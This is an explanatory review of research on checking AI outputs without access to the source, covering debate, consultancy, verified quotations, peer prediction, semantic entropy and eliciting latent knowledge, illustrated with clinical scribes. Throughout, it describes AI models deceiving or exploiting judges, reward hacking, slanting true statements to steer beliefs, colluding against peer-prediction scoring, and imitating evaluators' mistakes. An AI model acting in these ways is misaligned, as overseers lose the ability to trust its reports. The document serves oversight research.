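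Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

One model's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a lying model has to defend every statement it makes, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw. If that claim is true, training models to win debates should also train them to be honest.

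### Narrowing the disagreement

An example from arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice must therefore say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob, who has counted correctly, names a half where she is wrong, and Alice must divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about only one number, and the judge tests it.

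The judge never sees most of the evidence. She relies on Bob to find the false part of Alice's claim, and on Alice's earlier answers to stop Alice from changing her story. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer. Holding Alice to her original answer keeps debates short, since the models follow one line of argument instead of listing every consideration.

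Irving and colleagues proved that if both models play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time. A judge who examines an answer from just one model can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think NP is much smaller than PSPACE. The researchers offer this as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly.

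The proof also assumes that the judge can check the last claim. Checking whether a number is prime takes only arithmetic, but in the dispute about chest pain, the last claim is that a patient said certain words. If the recording is gone, the attacker will insist that she said them, the defender will deny it, and the judge will be left with a much smaller question that he or she still can't answer.

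Irving and colleagues suggest that when a source is too large to show to a judge, the models reveal small parts of it. They add that this works only if the models can't fake those parts. For example, two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin.

Later theory has the same requirement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 version of debate in which one model reports an estimate at each step of a long computation and its opponent can stop at any step it disputes. The judge settles the disputed step by consulting an *oracle*, which stands for human judgment or outside evidence such as search results and sensor readings. If the only relevant evidence was an erased recording, the judge has no oracle to consult.

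### A judge who saw six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a program to recognise a digit from six of its lit pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. The program then judged debates in which one player argued for the true digit, the other argued for a false one, and each revealed three pixels. It picked the right digit in 88.9% of cases. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

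The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without this requirement, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A review that uses debate should therefore make both models state their answers before they argue.

The judge was still especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The researchers suspect this was because players could reveal only lit pixels. The honest player could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. Quotations have a similar limit, because no single quotation can show that a patient never mentioned something.

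In an informal version, people debated whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. The judge could still learn about other parts of the photograph, because debaters could describe them without revealing them. If Alice falsely claimed that a certain spot was green, Bob could use his pixel to expose her. If he didn't, the judge could infer that she was telling the truth. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult against people who knew how to play.

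This suggests a use for recordings in restricted storage. A clinic could let each model require staff to play one short passage. Most disputes might never need this, because the possibility of playback would discourage models from misquoting the patient, much as reviewers work more carefully when someone might repeat their review. This deterrent works only while the clinic still has the recording.

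### Debates about hidden stories

The first experiments with text found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Freelance writers who had read a story argued for either a right or a wrong answer and attached up to three excerpts. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look through the story. The workers did better with the excerpts, but adding the arguments didn't help further.

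In that experiment, neither side replied to the other's argument. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a written reply to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they had only the story and the excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and replies. The difference could be due to chance.

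In both experiments the judges could look for the answer in the story, so the arguments could add less. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which judges could not read the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, debated in some sessions and judged in others. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges had little information at the start, and in 91% of debates their first estimate for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

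These judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. In 96 consultancies, where one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, the judges were right 74% of the time (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. But the team introduced consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, so changes in who took part or how practised they were may explain some of the difference.

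The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest side can supply that evidence without being asked. But the honest side has to find the evidence first, and in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, it had left out important evidence from the story.

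When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the judges, both people and language models, never saw the story.

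| Experiment and judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (from earlier readers) |
| Khan and colleagues, language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy when guessing and its accuracy when reading the story. Human judges did better, and their confidence helped indicate whether they were right. In Khan and colleagues' study, verdicts that people gave with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time. A review could accept verdicts this confident and send the remaining questions to someone who can read the source.

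More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. When both debaters argue better, the one with the right answer gains more because the story contains more support for that answer. A consultant defending a wrong answer has no opponent to expose the error. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

### Why these debates needed verified quotations

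The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment put their quotations between special markers. Software searched the story for each quotation and labelled it verified if the words matched exactly and unverified if they didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but the model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

To measure how much the quotations contributed, the researchers ran versions in which the models could only quote, only argue, or do both. The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues had also benefited from the excerpts but not from the arguments. Debate therefore seems to help judges who cannot read the source mainly because it gives two debaters who can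 read it a reason to find the most relevant passages.

This makes debate a partial remedy for selective quotation, since the attacker can quote the remark about the stairs that the defender left out.

Without verified quotations, Khan and colleagues warn, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no means of discovering this. A real review may have no way to verify quotations:

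- **The source is confidential.** A hospital might let software search a psychiatric record that its billing staff may not read. Verification works here, although every quotation discloses a little of the record.
- **Only a transcript survives.** The software will then verify anything the speech recogniser invented, and because both debaters have read the same transcript, neither has a reason to question it.
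- **Nobody recorded the event.** The software has nothing to search, and the models know no more about what happened than the people who told them.

The debaters must also have no control over the software that checks quotations. If a debater could mark its own quotations as verified, the judge would have only its word that they match the source.

### Is a hidden text a fair test?

Kenton and colleagues argue that hiding the text from the judge is an artificial stand-in for differences in ability. They also doubt that people supervising very capable AI would have a trusted tool for checking quotations.

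Their experiments support the objection. They tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On these, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering without help. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate helped slightly or not at all. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only sets.

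Debate may help human judges more than model judges when the judges lack expertise rather than access to a document. In the experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of a claim. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. Even after debate, their accuracy was still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. When small groups cast weighted votes after a debate, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

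Most of the weaker models that judged the same kind of claim showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. No text was hidden from any of these judges, so the results can't show how people or newer models would do when one is.

Someone reviewing a confidential file has the same problem as a judge who cannot read the story being debated, so the strong results on hidden stories are more relevant than the weak ones on mathematics and logic. But Kenton and colleagues also found that every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article. If a reviewer is allowed to see the source and has time to read it, a debate about it is a poor substitute.

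The stories also suit debate better than a clinical note does. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers knew that one was right. A note contains dozens of claims and comes with no rival version, so someone first has to turn it into questions, such as "Did the patient report chest pain?", and anything they don't ask about isn't debated. To address this, the attacking model could choose the question. It could read the transcript, name the most serious fact missing from the note and quote the passage. The judge would then only have to decide whether the fact mattered, which is much easier than thinking to ask about it. None of these experiments tested debate on omissions.

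### A fairer rival for debate

Most of these experiments compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time. This is a weak baseline, because few people would use a scribe that was wrong that often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by Sudhir and others that criticises this baseline for the same reason.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a more realistic version, in which the consultant chose which answer to defend. On questions about hidden articles, it chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate, because they could do well by agreeing with a consultant that was usually right. But they were much worse at noticing when the consultant was wrong.

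Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 claims and 880 are right. With consultancy, a judge accepts 95% of the right claims and rejects 20% of the wrong ones. With debate, the judge accepts 88% of the right claims and rejects 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Right claims rejected | Wrong claims accepted | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 44 | 96 | 86% |
| Debate | 106 | 60 | 83% |

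Consultancy has the better overall score, but debate lets through 36 fewer errors. A clinic would probably prefer debate for drug allergies, where accepting a wrong claim can kill someone and rejecting a correct one only leads to a phone call. It could trust the model on the spelling of a street name.

Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. They recruited 192 participants to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Anyone testing a debate system should therefore report how many of the model's errors the judges caught, as well as the judges' overall accuracy.

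### When a few fact checks make the judge worse

A small experiment in 2026 tried debate without quotations. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and wrote 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized language model, read the description and argued for three rounds. The judge, which had not read the description, could then send a limited number of claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the model that had the description. The fact-checker could reply that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it.

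The table shows how often the dishonest side won. Except in the last row, each figure comes from 318 debates.

| Fact checks allowed | Judge the same size as the debaters (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

With two fact checks, the larger judge's errors rose from about 6 to about 30. The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two causes.

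About 60% of the larger judge's new errors came from misleading replies by the fact-checker. In one case, the honest side said that a government body paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied that the text did not address the claim. Instead it answered "no", which made an honest argument look false.

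About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors instead came from asking about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, then treating the confirmation as support for the whole argument.

The perfect score with twenty checks is weak evidence. With only 39 debates, the dishonest side could have a true success rate of up to about 7% and still win none of them. The result may also be a poor guide to harder cases, because the larger judge was already right 98% of the time with no checks at all. The experimenter did not report how often that judge could pick the right answer without a debate, so some of the wrong answers may have been easy to spot.

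The design may explain why checks did harm here when verified quotations helped elsewhere. In the experiments with hidden stories, debaters who had read the text chose the evidence, and their opponents could respond to it. Here, a judge who had not read the text chose what to check after the debate was over, so the honest side could not explain that a confirmed fact was irrelevant. Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly. Until someone does, a reviewer who can make only a few checks could let each side nominate one and comment on the result. Before running a check, the reviewer should also write down which answer each possible result would favour, and skip the check if they would all favour the same one.

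### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but most of these experiments only told already trained models to argue. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early exception that trained versions of Claude 2 to write arguments for both answers to a QuALITY question about a story hidden from the judge. The debater earned more reward the more strongly a judge model favoured the answer it was arguing for. Software again marked which quotations were genuine.

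The judge trained alongside the debater, using questions whose answers the researchers knew. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%. The two sides wrote without seeing each other's arguments, so rebuttal can't explain the gain. A clinic that destroys its audio could not train a judge this way on its own notes, because it has no record of which notes were right. It could train the judge on consultations that patients had allowed it to record and keep, and hope the judge's skill carried over to its other notes.

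*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a judge's verdict is accurate enough to serve as a reward. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

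The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique was as useful as a longer exchange.

The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions in the two pairs where it made no difference. The judge also checked the solutions much less often once a critic had commented, and treated the critic's objection as evidence without testing it. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis.

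It is discouraging for anyone who lacks the source. These judges could check an objection because they had the problem and the solution. A judge without the transcript can't check a critic's objection that the patient said something else, and can only decide whether to believe the critic, unless the objection comes with a verified quotation.

Carro and colleagues describe two other papers from 2026 on training models to debate. In one, by Wells and others, training with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and others, debate training led to less *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) than standard training on an AI judge's feedback.

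Both results could be true of the same system, since an opponent can expose some tricks and miss others. A judge who can't see the source is probably easier to exploit, because a debater can misstate the source with little risk unless the opponent can prove the statement false. Developers who train models this way should check some verdicts against the source throughout training, since a debater that wins more often might be becoming more accurate or more deceptive.

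### True statements that mislead

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose two models debate whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. Several passages in her record would prove that she is, including one from a visit about a rash and one from a hospital admission after an overdose. A model that had learned to make patients look unreliable could quote the overdose passage. It would win honestly, but the judge would think less of the patient.

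Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility mathematically. In the version of debate they study, a model reports a probability at each step, and the judge upholds a challenge only if the error is large enough. The model can therefore shift its reports slightly without losing. If it always shifts them in a direction that depends on an unrelated fact, the reports gradually reveal that fact to the judge. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can still reach the right verdict on the original question.

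Holland and colleagues propose that the opposing model also look for small errors that keep pointing the same way over many rounds. This leaves less room for hidden influence but gives the judge more work. Their analysis is theoretical and did not involve real models or human judges, but they cite a 2026 paper by Hu and others as evidence that language models can manipulate people's beliefs without making directly false claims.

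A judge who sees only what the debaters quote may lack the context for a damaging passage. The judge may not know that the overdose was accidental, and neither debater has a reason to mention it, because it has no bearing on the allergy. The clinic could at least stop the damaging impression from spreading by sending the pharmacist only the verdict and a reference to the entry that settled it. The pharmacist doesn't need the transcript of the debate.

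## Judging an output when nobody can recover the source

Without a recording or transcript, a debate can't settle what a patient said, but the reviewer can still look for indirect evidence. Separate reports of the event may agree, the AI may give the same account each time it is asked, people who were present may have a reason to report honestly, and the model's internal signals may contain information that its output leaves out. This evidence is weaker than checking the source, and much of it has to be collected before the source disappears.

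### When two reports agree

Suppose two people transcribe the same consultation and the clinic then deletes the recording. Each transcriber gets 10% of the items wrong, such as drug names and doses. In the worst case, whenever both get an item wrong, they write the same wrong thing, so comparing the transcripts never exposes the mistake. The more often both get the same item wrong, the less a reviewer can trust an item on which they agree.

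If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items and both are right on 81%. The share of agreed items that are wrong is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 1.2%

If the second transcriber repeats 60% of the first's errors, both are wrong on 6% of items and both are right on 86%:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.86) ≈ 6.5%

| The second transcriber's errors | Items on which the two agree | Agreed items that are wrong |
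|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first's | 82% | 1.2% |
| Repeat 60% of the first's | 92% | 6.5% |
| Repeat all of the first's | 100% | 10% |

The transcribers agree most often in the case where their agreement is the weakest evidence of accuracy. A reviewer who has only the two transcripts can't tell which row applies. Agreement on 92% of items could also come from two independent transcribers who each get about 4% of items wrong. In that case, only 0.2% of the agreed items would be wrong. To tell these cases apart, the clinic has to check both transcribers' work against some recordings it has kept.

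Agreement between two transcribers also can't reveal something they both left out. A second report adds little if it shares a cause of error with the first, such as a microphone too far from the patient.

### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same errors, even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

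Models from the same company tended to share more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Shared mistakes also affect LLM judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

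In the transcriber example, 60% is the share of the first transcriber's errors that the second repeats. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and 60% is the share on which the models gave the same wrong answer. If two models independently err on 10% of questions each, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, only 0.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. A reviewer therefore also needs to know how often two models fail on the same question.

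In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a measure that combines the two. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, took every case in which at least one of a pair was wrong, and counted how often both had given the same wrong answer. Among four pairs chosen to show the range on difficult science questions, the share ran from 2% to 47%. In the transcriber example, it would be 5% if the errors were independent and 43% if the second transcriber repeated 60% of the first's errors. The comparison is rough because models that are wrong more often also give the same wrong answer more often by chance. After a correction for chance, the pairs still shared more errors than expected on average.

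Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They collected the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and estimated how many patterns two models' texts shared by measuring how much a file-compression program gained from compressing them together. They then removed the part of that gain due only to the characters each model used. Pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as pairs with the most similar ones. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference to this overlap. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a review more accurate.

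Overlap may be lower when models write their own answers, since there are many more ways to be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected trivia and science questions on which the model Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company, consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. This is a strict measure, because it leaves out questions on which Llama made the same mistake only some of the time.

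These studies tested knowledge and reasoning rather than transcription. For speech, the results from Koenecke and colleagues are more encouraging, since other companies' recognisers did not produce the false text that Whisper added. But a clinic that wants to check Whisper's transcript against another recogniser's has to run the other recogniser before it erases the audio.

### Asking one model several times

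A reviewer with access to only one model can ask it the same question repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model with little basis for an answer may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score:

1. The model answers the question several times, ten in the main experiments.
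2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. The software calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The score is the *semantic entropy*, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the probability in each group. In the simplest version, p is just the share of the answers. Suppose a model drafts a note ten times from the same transcript, and the dose is 50 mg in six drafts, 5 mg in three and 15 mg in one:

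−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten identical doses would score 0, and ten different ones would score ln 10, or about 2.3. A reviewer could send the highest-scoring details back to the clinician.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, using six models. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for an entropy score that treated every rewording as a new answer. For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies, split them into 150 factual claims and turned each claim into questions. They then asked the model those questions afresh and checked whether its answers stayed the same. A clinic could split a note into claims in the same way.

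The method raises some false alarms. When a model gave a launch date sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the software treated these as different answers. *BEACON* (2026) reports a weaker result on its own benchmark, 60% instead of 79%, although it promotes a rival detector that scored 82%.

A more serious problem is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch *confabulations*, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it doesn't help with systematic errors, such as a misconception learned from the training data. Tan and colleagues measured how badly it fails on these by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and separating the errors that never varied from those that did. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy ranked right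 and wrong answers correctly 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they didn't (random guessing would give 50%).

Consistent errors may also make up a growing share of the errors that remain. In families of Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. They tested models from 2024, so newer ones may differ.

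For a clinical note, perfect consistency shows only that the model reads its input the same way each time. If the transcript has "two days" where the patient said "two hours", all ten drafts will repeat the error and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method without source text because their models made too few errors when they had it. Their results therefore show how well the method finds gaps in a model's knowledge, but only suggest how well it would find mistakes in a summary.

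### Rewarding honest reports without an answer key

Accounts from people who were present can sometimes replace a lost recording, but those people may not think carefully, or may prefer to say what everyone else says. They can't be paid for accuracy if nobody knows the right answer. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed *peer prediction*, which scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's.

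Their numerical example is about product reviews, but the same numbers can apply to an AI's summary of a meeting that nobody recorded. Two people who attended each say whether the summary is fair. Half of such summaries are good. A good one seems fair to 85% of attendees, and a poor one to 45%.

Suppose Ana thinks the summary is unfair. Her opinion makes it more likely that the summary is poor, but she should still see a 54% chance that the other attendee, Ben, will call it fair. If the organiser simply paid them for agreeing, Ana would expect to earn more by saying "fair".

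Peer prediction instead treats Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's. If she says "unfair", the organiser calculates a 54% chance that Ben will say "fair". If she says "fair", the organiser calculates 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability this forecast assigned to Ben's actual report.

| Ana's report | Score if Ben says "fair" | Score if Ben says "unfair" | Her expected score |
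|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfair" (honest) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) ≈ −0.69 |
| "Fair" (false) | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) ≈ −0.75 |

Ana gets a better expected score by being honest. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive, and scale up all the scores to make careful thought worth her time.

This works only under strong assumptions. Ana must expect Ben to be honest. The organiser must know how often good and poor summaries seem fair, and Ana must share those beliefs. She must care about her average payment and not about avoiding risk. Above all, both must have attended the meeting. Two people who have only read the summary have no separate impressions of the meeting to report, and could earn good scores by judging whether the summary was well written.

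Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If Ana and Ben both say "fair" whatever they think, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, and neither could gain by switching to "unfair" alone. Two honest attendees would average about −0.63, so always saying "fair" scores better than honesty, but it gives the organiser no information. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments. Ana and Ben might not need to plan it, since "fair" is the obvious answer for anyone who wants to finish quickly.

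In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) removed one of these assumptions. People must still share the same background beliefs, but the organiser no longer has to know them. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scoring favours answers that are more common than people predicted, because someone who holds an opinion tends to expect it to be more widespread than others do.

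Suppose 30% of the people at a large meeting say the summary omitted an important objection, and people had predicted 20% on average. Those who reported the omission score ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41 for their answer, and the others score ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions and separately rewards accurate ones.) An honest answer gives the best expected score, even for someone who expects to be in the minority. If everyone says "fair" and predicts that everyone else will too, each answer scores ln(1/1) = 0, so people no longer gain by giving the lazy answer.

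The original guarantee needs a large number of respondents. A town-hall meeting might provide enough, but a medical consultation with two or three people would not.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, both with and without seeing another's:

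score = ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

An answer earns a high score if it helps the expert predict what the other models wrote. The expert doesn't judge whether any answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to its size.) They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge with 7 billion parameters.

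Peer prediction benefited from using a weak expert. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so seeing another model's answer changes its predictions very little. A weak expert relies on the other answers, so its predictions depend much more on whether those answers are helpful or misleading.

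The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is a bad sign for reviewing notes, because what a patient said about her tablets is more like general knowledge than a theorem, in that nobody can work it out by reasoning.

Collusion was also a problem. In groups of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert penalised a single deceptive model but rewarded deception when two or more were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured the honest models when two were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. The researchers prove that honesty is close to the best strategy if the group is large and varied enough, but the proof doesn't cover models that deceive together. Models that share an honest mistake could cause similar trouble, since each one's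 wrong answer would help predict the others'.

### The diamond and the camera

An AI may have processed information that its account leaves out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of extracting such information. Its hypothetical example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and its owners choose actions whose predicted video looks good.

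A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the AI may have had to represent the theft and the picture internally. The report aims to recover facts that are "not visible on camera but would change our evaluation", as quoted in GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the AI's internal signals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers would train it on cases where people know the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two kinds of reporter this training could produce. A *direct translator* reports what the AI's internal signals represent. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the evidence people can see.

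If people label the training cases correctly, both reporters get every answer right. When a picture covers the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. Developers can stage some thefts and add them to the training data, but they can't label tampering that is too subtle for them to notice. If they mislabel such cases, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes. RLHF creates a similar incentive when raters see only part of what a model did.

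The same could happen with an ambient scribe. Suppose developers train a reporter to classify each sentence in a note as true or false, using labels from reviewers who had only the transcripts. A reporter that learned to predict the reviewers' labels would classify "two days" as true, even if the scribe's internal signals still held some trace of the word "hours".

### Where work on the problem stands

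Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematical form. They call an answer honest if it gives what the AI considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. An AI that is capable enough and has enough information will be truthful whenever it is honest, which might suggest that rewarding true answers is sufficient. The researchers prove that it isn't, in two cases:

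- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally will reproduce the evaluator's judgments, including the mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that imitates the evaluator.

One example is an AI trained to say whether computer code is correct, with labels from an engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict either the code's correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two predictions differ only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

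The second result is about what training can guarantee, and it doesn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the AIs that do equally well. Real training might favour honest reporters, or it might favour simulators if people's judgments are easier to learn. The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues worried that an advanced AI might not, which would make even defining an honest answer difficult. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but their theorem doesn't rule out methods that use evidence other than the AI's behaviour.

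One such method is a *probe*, a small program trained to detect wrong answers from a model's internal signals. Tan and colleagues tested probes on the consistent errors that semantic entropy missed. Probes trained on trivia and tested on science questions, or the reverse, ranked right and wrong answers correctly 69–79% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For errors that varied, they did so 86–92% of the time. Adding a second probe, which used the internal signals of a different model as it processed the same answer, raised the range for consistent errors to 79–88%.

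This is clearly better than chance, and it shows that a model's internal signals can contain evidence of an error even when the model repeats that error every time. But researchers had to train the probes on questions with known answers, so it is uncertain whether the probes would recognise errors too subtle for people to label. The probes may also have learned features specific to false trivia, which would be little help in detecting a false report of a conversation.

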